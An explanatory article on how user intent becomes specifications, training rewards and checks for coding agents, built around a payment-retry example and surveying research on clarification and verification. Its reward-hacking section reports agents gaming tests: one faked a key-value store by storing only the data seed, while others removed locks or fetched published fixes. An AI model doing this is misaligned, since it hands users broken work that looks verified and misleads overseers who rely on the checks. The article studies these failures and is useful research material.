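# Turning human goals into rules, rewards and checks for coding agents

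## The steps from a person's goal to an agent's behaviour

A coding agent is a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, that runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing, running and testing software. A person types a request, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the model stops and hands over its work. The harness also supplies the model's tools, context and permissions. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (January 2026) describes this loop between user, model and tools as the core of the company's own coding agent. An agent can have just a few tools. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the agents they tested eight: four to list, read, write and edit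 files, one to replay a recorded run of the project, one to run scripts in a sandbox, one to question the user and one to submit the work.

The agent's loop does not include the person's goal itself. According to InfoQ's (2026) summary of OpenAI's account, the harness starts each turn by assembling a prompt from general instructions such as coding standards, a list of tools, and inputs that can include an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, where a team leaves rules and context for agents. The model works from that text. During training, it often had only a numerical score to learn from, and after it finishes a task, somebody runs tests or reads the result. The text, the score and the tests all stand in for the user's intent, which is what the user wants to be true when the work is done, whether or not they stated it. A measurable substitute for intent is called a proxy.

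*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from UC Berkeley, argues that users generally cannot write out their intent in full for open, changing systems. Intent has no authoritative recorded form, because once somebody writes it down, the text is a requirement, and a partial one. People can often judge a concrete behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement, and they discover some of what they want only by using the software. For example, a manager may realise only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund that large refunds need human approval.

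### A retry module for a checkout

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a payment case. Payments at a shop's checkout repeatedly time out, so the user gives the agent a sensible one-line instruction, "Add a retry module to pay again". But a timeout means only that no answer came back in time, and the project's request logs show that the payment service has usually taken the money already and only the response was lost. In those cases, paying again charges the customer twice. The user needs each order to produce exactly one charge, but the instruction leaves this out because the user only partly understood the fault.

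The stated requirements are what the instruction says, which here is to retry the payment. The true requirements are everything the finished work must satisfy, including charging only once. The difference between the two is the specification gap. The inferred requirements are the agent's working estimate of the true requirements, which it can improve by reading the logs. Liu and colleagues write each true requirement as a yes-or-no function r of the finished project, equal to 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails. They define the outcome as the product r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, so a single failure makes the outcome 0. A retry module with tidy code, good logging and no more timeouts still has an outcome of 0 if it charges anyone twice.

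In 100 recorded sessions between users and agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of initial instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added in later messages, 52% could have come from the project itself. The sample is small, and whether a requirement could have come from the project is a matter of judgement, but the figure suggests that the agent could have found about half of the missing information and could not have found the rest, even by reading logs.

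### From intent to rules, rewards and checks

Several pieces of writing, by different people at different times, stand between the user's intent and the agent's behaviour. A specification describes the required behaviour, in prose or in a form a machine can check. A rule is an instruction that holds across tasks. A reward is the number that training pushes the model to increase. A check is anything someone uses to evaluate the finished work. The losses in the last column are illustrative.

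| Step | Who supplies it | When it acts | What the retry example can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The user holds it; nobody has it in writing | Throughout | The user has never thought about lost responses |
| Stated requirements | The user | At the start of the task | The instruction omits the single charge |
| Specification | The user, an engineer or the agent | Before and during coding | "Retry failed payments" leaves "failed" undefined |
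| Rules | The project team or the agent's vendor | While the agent works | "Retry every network call three times" suits most calls and is wrong for payments |
| Rewards | The model's developer | In training, before the user arrives | Past training tasks paid for passing tests that ignored side effects |
| Checks | Engineers, the agent or a reviewer | On the result | The test's imitation payment service never loses a response |

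The table orders the steps by how concrete the goal has become, not by when they happen. The developer sets the rewards months before the user types anything, and the user cannot change them. Rules reach the model as text in its context, so they work only as far as the model follows them or the harness enforces them. A test suite can serve both as a reward while the model trains and as a check when an agent delivers its work. Anything that judges an agent's work in either role is called a verifier, which can be tests, a proof checker, a scoring guide, a second model or a person.

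Adding the missing sentence to the specification would not fully solve the problem. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down, and it can come from omission, ambiguity, conflicting demands or a later change of mind. The model gap is the difference between the conditions a check assumes and the conditions the software will meet ("model" here means a model of the environment). Suppose the shop writes "charge each order exactly once" into the specification, then tests the module against an imitation payment service that either charges and replies or does neither. A module that charges twice in real use would still pass, because the imitation service never charges without replying.

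There is also an evaluation gap when a check passes code that breaks a written requirement under the conditions the check assumes, usually because the tests do not cover every case. A machine-checked proof can close this gap, but it cannot show that the requirements and assumed conditions are the right ones. For example, a proof that the retry module meets its specification can hold even if the specification is wrong or the real payment service behaves differently from the assumed one.

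DeepMind researchers described a shorter version of this chain before coding agents existed. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small test worlds with a visible reward and a second score, hidden from the agent, for the behaviour they wanted. Where the two differed, they classed the fault as a specification problem. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened DeepMind's safety research blog with a post on specification, robustness and assurance, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, credit them with separating the ideal specification, which is what the designer had in mind, from the design specification, which is what the designer builds in. Techzine's *DeepMind wonders what failure means to artificial intelligence* attributes a third term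 to DeepMind, the revealed specification, which is how the system actually behaves. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain all three with a robot moving a mug. The ideal specification is that the robot moves the mug in good time and breaks nothing. The design specification is a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The revealed specification is whatever the robot then does. For a coding agent, intent corresponds to the ideal specification, observed behaviour to the revealed specification, and nearly everything in between to the design specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still separates specifying and validating the desired behaviour from designing a system to meet the specification and verifying that it does.

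### Rewards and reward hacking

Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, so that its outputs earn more reward. For coding tasks, the reward is often 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, without any information about why someone chose those tests. This includes reward hacking, which is behaviour that satisfies the verifier but defeats the intent behind it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) used the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

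Krentsel and colleagues discuss an agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its data from a predictable pattern, so the agent's code kept only the pattern's seed and recreated each value when a test read it. The requirements did not include keeping whatever a client supplies, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they would not have thought to write this down either.

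The retry module could have a similar problem. Suppose the reward is the share of checkouts that end with a confirmed payment. Code that keeps resubmitting a payment until it gets a response would score close to 100% but charge some customers three times.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on borderline cases. Krentsel and colleagues count a solution as reward hacking only if the optimisation selected it because it benefits from a requirement gap or a model gap. They include an agent that removes locks from a program to make it faster when the test workload is too light to expose the resulting errors, but not an ordinary timing bug that slips past the tests. *The Verification Horizon*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), treats reward hacking as a special kind of false positive in which the agent actively exploits leaked information, for instance by fetching the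 known fix from the internet. The difference matters when comparing reported rates, because the same trajectory (the full record of an agent's steps) may count under only one definition. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Reward hacking can also occur outside training, since an agent that repeatedly revises its code against one fixed test suite is also searching for whatever that suite will accept.

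An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. DeepMind (2022) described this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent whose training tasks happened never to involve money could earn every reward without cheating and still have learned the goal "make the error go away".

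### Too weak and too strong

Let A be the set of behaviours the user would accept, and C the set that a specification or check accepts. The specification or check is perfect if C = A. It is too weak if C contains a behaviour outside A, because it then accepts wrong work. It is too strong if A contains a behaviour outside C, because it then rejects correct work.

A check can be both too strong and too weak. For example, a test for the retry module might require exactly two payment calls after a timeout. This is too strong because it rejects a module that first checks with the payment service whether the charge went through and doesn't pay again if it did. It is also too weak because it can accept a module that charges twice.

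*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example. A program receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the first position at which the number occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if it is absent. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, the right answer is 1. A specification that requires only a position holding the number is too weak, because it also accepts 3. A specification that doesn't allow −1 is too strong, because it rejects the right answer when the number is 24. The conditions on inputs can also be too strong or too weak. Requiring a strictly increasing list excludes this one, because 20 repeats, while checking only the list's length allows unsorted lists.

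If a specification is too weak, a proof checker may certify an incorrect program, and if it is too strong, a correct program may fail to verify. The Qwen team notes that when the check serves as a reward in training, accepting wrong solutions reinforces them and rejecting right ones penalises correct behaviour.

Researchers usually describe these faults with the words "sound" and "complete", but two of the most important papers here use them in opposite senses. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if everything it accepts is right (C lies inside A) and complete if it accepts everything right (A lies inside C). *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects incorrect ones.

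| Fault | Plain term | Agarwal and colleagues | Lahiri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts wrong behaviour | Too weak | Unsound | Incomplete |
| Rejects right behaviour | Too strong | Incomplete | Unsound |

Lahiri discusses a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists share elements. Lahiri therefore calls it sound but incomplete, while Agarwal and colleagues would call it complete but unsound. The term "too weak" avoids the confusion caused by these opposite usages.

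The two sets are hard to compare because nobody can list A, since, as Lahiri puts it, there is no oracle for a specification's correctness except the user. In practice, people compare the sets on samples. They take behaviours they know to be right or wrong and run the check on each.

### Three demands on a verifier

A verifier used for training has to do more than match the user's intent on a few samples. The Qwen team sets three requirements for it. Scalability is whether the verifier can produce its signal efficiently enough for the volume that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's true intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the verifier's judgements hold up on varied and adversarial inputs, and as the model optimising against them grows stronger.

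The team argues that most existing verifiers meet two of these. Tests run automatically in large numbers and are relatively hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of the intent. A test of the retry module covers the failures somebody thought of. A judge model, a language model that reads the work and scores it, can also run in large numbers, and it can assess things that no test covers. It could detect that the module never looks up earlier charges. But it could also give credit for a confident comment claiming that duplicates cannot happen, and a model trained against such a judge will tend to find whatever raises the score. Human experts understand the intent and are hard to fool. A payments engineer would probably ask about lost responses straight away, but no company can have that engineer review every attempt in a training run.

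The scheme is a useful rough guide, but it does not always hold. Calling tests "relatively robust" overstates their reliability, since agents in the team's own experiments passed them by retrieving published fixes. The claim that judge models are faithful also depends on the judge having the right context. A judge given the code and the instruction but not the payment logs will miss the same problems as the user for lack of that evidence. Krentsel and colleagues make this point about automated review in general. More reviewers working from the same incomplete documents may find more bugs, but they add no new evidence about what the user wants.

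The Qwen team also draws the stronger conclusion that no fixed reward remains effective as the model improves, so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier alongside it. This is persuasive for open-ended software, because optimisation keeps searching the region where C and A differ. It does not hold for every task, and Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where the only requirement is the correct sum, modulo 256, for every pair of inputs. People can state that requirement exactly, and a machine can check every case. If heat or power consumption also matters, checking the sums no longer covers everything the user wants. A checkout is much harder to specify and check completely, because it depends on a payment company, a network and customers.

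## Finding out what the user wants

An agent with an incomplete instruction can infer the missing requirement from the project, ask the user about it, or assume an answer. In the checkout example, the agent could read the payment logs and find that most timed-out payments went through. It could ask the user, "Can a payment that times out still have taken the money?" Or it could assume that a timed-out payment failed and write code that pays again. Agents do all three within a single task. No instruction covers every file name and error message, and an agent that asked about each of them would be useless.

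As a simple rule, the agent should ask when c < p × L, where c is the time a question takes, p is the chance of a wrong guess, and L is the time needed to fix one. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a question takes 5 minutes of the user's time, the agent has a 40% chance of guessing wrong about timed-out payments, and a wrong guess leads to 180 minutes of refunds and rewriting. The expected loss from guessing is 0.4 × 180 = 72 minutes, so the agent should ask. For the name of a log file, with a 30% chance of a wrong guess and a one-minute fix, the expected loss is 0.3 minutes, so the agent should pick a name without asking.

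Reading the project before asking lowers p, the chance of a wrong guess. If the logs cut it to 1%, the expected loss falls to 1.8 minutes and the question is no longer worth the interruption. A question also helps only if the user can answer it, so the rule becomes c < a × p × L, where a is the chance that the reply settles the matter. For a user who has never heard of lost responses, a might be 5%. Asking would then save an expected 0.05 × 72 = 3.6 minutes, less than the 5 minutes it takes, so the agent should look for the answer somewhere else.

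In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues develop a formal criterion for choosing which question to ask the user and when to stop asking. They separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the language model will predict. Only the first kind is a reason to question the user, so an agent that doesn't know how to write a database lock should read the documentation instead.

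In practice, agents have to estimate p and L themselves, and they seem to be bad at estimating L. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on 69 families of tasks in running and deploying software, all modelled on real incidents. The researchers varied how clear the intent was, how clearly the instruction identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets caused most of the actions on the wrong target. Cues about potential damage had only a weak effect, although the rule above implies that they should have had a strong one.

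Wrong assumptions are also hard to spot afterwards. In *the tests passed the patch still guessed*, a small experiment posted on LessWrong, the author gave an agent a feature request that didn't specify which part of the code should be responsible for a decision. The agent stopped to ask in five of nine runs. In the other four it changed the code without asking, and all four versions passed every test.

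### Inferring requirements from the project

Liu and colleagues describe an agent whose inferred requirements are at first the same as the stated ones. To learn the true requirements, the agent can deliver work and wait for the user to see the consequences and give a better instruction, or it can find the evidence before delivering anything. Liu and colleagues call an agent "outcome aligned" if it satisfies every true requirement while the instruction is still partial, which is possible only if it finds the evidence first.

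Their study of 100 real sessions found that about half of the useful later requirements were inferable. But the sessions averaged 17 user messages, and the annotators counted a requirement as inferable if anything earlier in the session pointed to it, including errors that the agent's own work had produced. An agent could probably have found a smaller share before writing any code.

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, to measure inference directly. Each task has five true requirements that a program can check. The team started with complete instructions, used a chain of AI agents to cut them down to what a plausible project owner would know, and had people review and repair the results. The shortened instructions cover at most two of the five requirements, and in 39% of the tasks they cover none. Some owners are also wrong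 about causes. But every project contains evidence for all five requirements, in its files or in the output of something the agent can run.

Each model worked under three conditions. In the full condition it received all five requirements in writing. In the partial condition it received the shortened instruction, along with a prompt to treat the owner's messages as evidence about the project. In the literal condition it received the shortened instruction and a prompt to do exactly what the owner asked and infer nothing further. After a failed submission, a simulated owner described a consequence, such as an order charged twice, and the agent could try again, up to four times in all. "Success" means meeting all five requirements, and "score" is the share of requirements met. These are the success rates, in percent, for four of the eight frontier models:

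| Model | Literal, first try | Partial, first try | Partial, after four tries | Full, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |

On the first try, the eight frontier models' success fell by 53 to 67 points from the full to the partial condition. Their scores fell by 23.4 to 42.5 points, which is still a lot given that the information they needed was in the project.

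The prompt to treat messages as evidence scored 16 to 34 points higher than the literal prompt. A team that adds such a prompt to its own agent would probably see a smaller gain, because the literal prompt forbids inference, which makes it a very low baseline.

Liu and colleagues tested a plan mode on three models and found that it did not help. The mode makes the agent investigate and write a plan before it may edit anything. Success stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. The results suggest that extra time for reading is not enough, though a test of one simple design on three models cannot rule out that better planning tools would help.

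In one task, three models used the same evidence differently. The owner wants a nightly check that compares the settings of several services with a saved baseline. The instruction states only one of the five requirements, that settings listed in a different order do not count as changes. One of the four unstated requirements is that a continuing fault must keep a single row in the record instead of getting a new row every night. Kimi-K3 worked out two unstated requirements from old records and met three of the five on its first try. GPT-5.6-Luna met one on its first try, but it learned from each complaint and met all five on the fourth. GPT-5.6-Sol met two and never improved. It removed the duplicate rows the owner had complained about, ran into another symptom of breaking the same rule, and then twice resubmitted its work unchanged.

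Liu and colleagues also read 100 failed attempts from the benchmark. In 25 of them, the agent invented a rule and defended it even though the project documented a different one. In 21, the agent ran a replay that printed the violation and then changed nothing. In 11, it fixed only the case the owner had reported. In 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it, and in 5 it never ran the experiment that would have settled the question. Another 4 attempts broke something that had worked. The remaining 24 ended in repeated identical calls or an overfull context, and more than half of these came from small open models.

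So agents usually had the evidence available and misused it. An agent working on the retry module can open the payment logs, see "charged" beside a timed-out order, and still write code that pays again. Agents find it easier to use evidence that appears when something runs than evidence they have to read. On the software tasks, where a replay tends to print the violation, frontier models under partial instructions reached 56% to 81% of their full-condition score. They reached only 30% to 66% on the research tasks, where the missing requirements concerned things like controls and budgets, and nothing crashed.

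### Inverse reward design

The idea of treating an instruction as evidence is older than coding agents. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied it to rewards. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, so her reward does not penalise lava. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward literally, it drives into it. The paper proposes that the robot should instead treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wants, given that she wrote it for a world without lava.

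They assume that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the environment the designer had in mind. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Here w̃ is the reward Alice wrote, as a list of weights on features such as grass and dirt, and M̃ is the environment she had in mind. The term φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that a robot following w̃ would meet in M̃. For a candidate true reward w, the product w·φ̃ measures how good that behaviour would be if w were what Alice wanted. The number β measures her competence as a designer, and P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees her reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards she could have written, included so that a candidate doesn't become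 more probable just by assigning a high value to every behaviour.

The retry module can serve as an illustration. Suppose the user was thinking only of failures in which no money moved, and could have written either "pay again" or "do nothing". The user might want one of three things: pay again whatever happens, get exactly one charge per order, or never retry. In the failures the user imagined, paying again is worth 3 and doing nothing is worth 0 under each of the first two candidates, and these values are swapped under "never retry". With β = 1, the chance that the user writes "pay again" is e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%, under either of the first two candidates and about 5% under "never retry". If all three candidates start out equally likely, then after the user writes "pay again", the probabilities are 49% for "pay again whatever happens", 49% for "exactly one charge" and 2% for "never retry".

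The instruction therefore rules out "never retry" almost completely, but it doesn't show which of the other two the user wants, because they differ only when a response gets lost. In the lava case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with cautious planning, so the robot takes a route that is acceptable under all the likely candidates. In small grid worlds, this worked substantially better than following the written reward literally. A retry module can do the equivalent by looking up the first payment before making a second.

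The theory applies only partly to coding agents. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. The checkout's owner has never thought about lost responses, so part of what the agent needs is a fact about the payment service that nobody knows. The formula also requires a list of candidates and a description of the environment the designer had in mind. A coding agent has to come up with the candidate "exactly one charge" itself before it can assign it a probability, and it can only guess which failures the user was imagining. But unlike the robot in the grid world, which could only keep away from the lava, the agent can open the logs and find out what a timeout means.

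### Asking the user

When the user has the missing information, asking for it helps a great deal. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from the problem descriptions in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests. Agents performed up to 74% better when they could question a simulated user than when they could not.

The harder part is knowing when to ask. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating agents that asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. But *CONTRA* (2026) compared this approach with others under a limit of five questions per task, and found that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. Its own method searches widely for possible questions, then keeps only those whose answers would change the program's behaviour. With all four agents tested, this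 method best balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones. Training can also improve the decision. On general instructions rather than coding tasks, an agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones, and judged correctly whether a question was needed in 83.95% of all cases.

Agents also differ in how efficiently they ask. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven agents on 2,250 vague programming problems, made by writing three versions of each of 750 original problems. One version left out the goal, one left out technical conditions, and one replaced a precise term with a loose one. To clear up a missing condition, GPT5-Coder needed 1.493 turns of conversation on average and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.396. Skill at the opening question correlated only weakly (0.32) with skill in a longer conversation.

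Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied what makes a question worth asking. They hid different kinds of information from 700 software issues and estimated how much each kind contributed to solving them. The estimate was highest for error messages and similar evidence of the failure. It was well above the estimate for descriptions of the expected behaviour, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They also compared answerable questions with unanswerable ones. Users can usually provide something they can see or do, such as sharing an error trace or giving a version number, but they usually can't answer questions about the program's internals, such as the order in which its middleware runs.

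The team then trained a small model, Clariti, to ask questions that were relevant, answerable, varied and not already answered in the issue. They tested it on 250 issues with the same coding agent throughout:

| Questions from | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent sees the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

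The gap between Clariti and GPT-5 is three issues out of 250, so the two are about equally successful, and Clariti's advantage is that it asks fewer questions. Without the answerability reward in training, success dropped to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions asked. Even with the full training, the complete issue contained new and relevant answers to only about 37% of Clariti's questions.

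An agent can learn what the user wants and still fail to build it. In *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build whole projects from vague product requests and could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases across 480 tasks in 12 programming languages. On a 50-task subset, GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the cases when allowed 8 questions and 37.4% when allowed 16. With 24 questions, it uncovered more of the hidden requirements but passed 34.4%.

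In a further experiment with GLM-5.1, Peng and colleagues put some example cases into the agent's workspace as files it could run. The pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though the agent could already get the same examples by asking. This suggests that the agent had trouble using answers it got in conversation. Such answers are easy to forget or misapply over a long task, whereas a runnable example fails visibly each time the code gets it wrong. A final pass rate alone cannot separate poor questions from poor use of the answers, so *SWE-Clar* (2026) scores the two separately, with questions about the requirements for the first and acceptance tests for the second.

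### Asking with examples: TiCoder

Since runnable examples work so well, an agent can put its questions in that form from the start. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and university collaborators, does this. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests, each pairing an input with an expected output.
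3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
4. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and shows it to the user.
5. The user answers that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the function has no defined behaviour for that input. In one version the user can also supply the correct output.
6. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer, then returns to step 4 until it runs out of useful tests or reaches a set number of questions.
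7. The user receives the remaining programs in ranked order, together with the approved tests.

In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), when a user approves a test, the system removes every program that disagrees with it, and when the user rejects a test, the system removes every program that agrees. Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. One generated test gives [2, 2] as the result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. By rejecting it, a user tells the system to drop repeats without having to think of the issue in advance.

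To choose the test in step 4, TiCoder divides the size of the smaller group of programs by the size of the larger. A test that six programs pass and four fail scores 4/6, or 0.67, and a 9–1 split scores 1/9, or 0.11. Suppose there are ten candidate programs, each equally likely to behave as the user wants. With a 6–4 split, the user's answer has a 60% chance of removing four programs and a 40% chance of removing six, so it removes 4.8 on average. With a 9–1 split, it has a 90% chance of removing one program and a 10% chance of removing nine, for an average of 1.8. The user's effort is about the same either way, but the 6–4 answer carries 0.97 bits of information and the 9–1 answer carries 0.47.

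Suppose the agent drafts ten versions of the retry module. Six pay again straight after a timeout, and four look up the earlier payment first. In one test, a mock payment service takes the money but loses the reply, and the test passes only if the customer is charged once. This test splits the drafts 6–4, so it goes near the top of the list shown to the user, and any shop owner will approve it. But TiCoder looks for points where the model's drafts differ, so it can miss a mistake they all share. If all ten drafts paid again, no test about lost replies would split them, so every such test would score 0 and the system would have no reason to show one to the user.

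Fakhoury and colleagues tested the workflow with 15 programmers, comparing two versions of it with ordinary code suggestions. According to Lahiri, who worked on the study, the share of AI-written code that participants judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%, and they reported significantly less mental effort. In a larger automated test, with four models and two sets of Python problems, the share of problems for which the first suggested program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points within five answers. Those answers came from a reference solution and were always definite and correct, so real users would probably gain less. The study with programmers was also small and used short, self-contained functions. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that the approach may fail when a test needs elaborate supporting code that users cannot judge, and a test that needs an imitation payment service could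 easily have this problem.

### When the user does not know the answer

An obvious objection to relying on questions is that users cannot answer them about requirements they do not know they have. Most of the benchmark results do not address this objection. The simulated users in *ICAE-Bench*, *SWE-Clar* and the Clariti experiments all draw on the complete requirements, so a well-aimed question gets a correct answer. In TiGanEval, agents could also question the owner, but the owner had only partial information and replied "I do not know" to anything beyond it. The large losses in the partial condition occurred even though agents could ask questions.

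The objection is weaker for requirements that the user knows but has forgotten to mention. In *Interactive Prompting Assistant*, Le, Le-Anh and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that asks questions while someone is still writing the instruction. They tested it on 100 tasks with 353 deliberately placed gaps and conflicts, using language models as the writers. Asking questions both during writing and at the end resolved 4.5 to 13.0 percentage points more of these problems than asking only at the end. The tool worked mainly as a reminder, recovering forgotten requirements 2.3 to 5.0 times as often as it newly repaired ambiguities or contradictions.

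A question can make things worse when the user is mistaken. In an example from Le and colleagues, the tool asks a user describing a checkout what should happen if a payment fails or is not confirmed. The user adds that if payment fails or times out, the cart stays unchanged and no order is created. In a shop where timed-out payments have usually gone through, this rule would leave customers charged without an order, and the agent would now have the user's mistake as a written requirement.

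The best way around the problem is to look at the evidence first, then ask the user about consequences. The checkout's owner could not have listed "handle lost responses" as a requirement, but can say immediately whether a customer should pay twice. So the agent reads the logs, then might write (with illustrative numbers): "Of the last 50 payments that timed out, 46 had gone through. Retrying them would charge those customers twice, so the module will look up the first payment before it retries. If the lookup also fails, should the module hold the order or cancel it?" The agent can learn from the logs how the payment service behaves, which the owner did not know. Only the owner can answer the remaining question, because it depends on how long the shop is willing to keep a customer waiting.

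## Writing a specification a machine can check, and testing it

The shop owner has now said that no customer should pay twice, but no program can check code against a sentence in a chat. Somebody, usually the agent, has to turn it into a specification with only one reading. Lahiri shows why this step matters with the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user could want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that repeats. A language model typically keeps one copy, with no note that the request has two readings.

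### From tests to proofs

Lahiri places specifications on a spectrum from partial to complete. A specification can include preconditions, which describe the inputs a piece of code may receive, and postconditions, which describe the outputs it may return.

| Kind of specification | What it guarantees | What it costs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests: inputs with their expected outputs | Right behaviour on those inputs | Minutes, and most users can read one | Always, starting where a request has two readings |
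| Code contracts: conditions the program checks as it runs | An alarm whenever a real run breaks the condition | Some running time, and care in wording the condition | When one short condition covers many inputs |
| Logical contracts: conditions a verifier proves in advance | No permitted input can break the condition | A special language, proof hints and often an expert | For small, stable code where a failure is very expensive |
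| Domain-specific languages: a notation for one kind of program, with a compiler that generates the code | The code matches the description | Somebody must first build the language and its compiler | For many programs of one kind, especially where bugs are security holes |

A test requiring the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 to give 1, 3, 4 settles what "remove duplicates" means, but a program that returned 1, 3, 4 for every input would also pass. A postcondition covers every input, and language models can write useful ones. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had models write postconditions from descriptions of functions. They counted a postcondition as correct if it never rejected the reference program's output in tests. GPT-4 produced a correct one for up to 96% of the problems in a Python benchmark,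 and the correct ones rejected up to 81% of buggy programs on average. On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, the generated postconditions caught 64, which Lahiri puts at about one in eight. Models often wrote a single condition meant to cover everything a function does, and got it wrong. Asking for one aspect, such as "the result contains no spaces", produced simpler conditions that were more often right.

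Even a short postcondition is easy to get wrong. For the task of removing every number that occurs more than once in a list, Endres and colleagues give a postcondition that requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. An empty list satisfies it. Lahiri's later version also requires every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the result. That excludes the empty list, but the postcondition still accepts 1, 1, 3, 4 when the correct result is 1, 3, 4, because it doesn't forbid repeats in the result.

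For the retry module, when a code contract is checked matters as much as its wording. A postcondition that counts the charges on an order would fail only after the customer had paid twice. A precondition on the payment step, "this order has no earlier charge", prevents the second payment.

With a logical contract, nobody has to wait for a bad run to expose a fault. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer writes conditions with phrases like "for every position in the list", and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets them for all permitted inputs. The proof usually needs hints written by a person or a model. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), puts the usual amount of proof at three to ten lines per line of code. Lahiri also points out that the results so far mostly concern self-contained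 functions, whereas real software has side effects and shared state. To prove anything about the retry module, somebody would also have to describe the payment service formally, including the possibility of lost replies.

Domain-specific languages avoid much of this effort by handling only a narrow kind of task. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) deals with programs that read network messages, where mistakes are dangerous because attackers control the input. The Linux kernel's reader for one common message header contained a memory error for nearly 20 years. An engineer describes the layout of a message in a language called 3D, and a compiler turns the description into C code with a proof that the code accepts exactly the messages described. Writing these descriptions by hand is slow; Microsoft engineers needed 18 months for about 5,000 lines.

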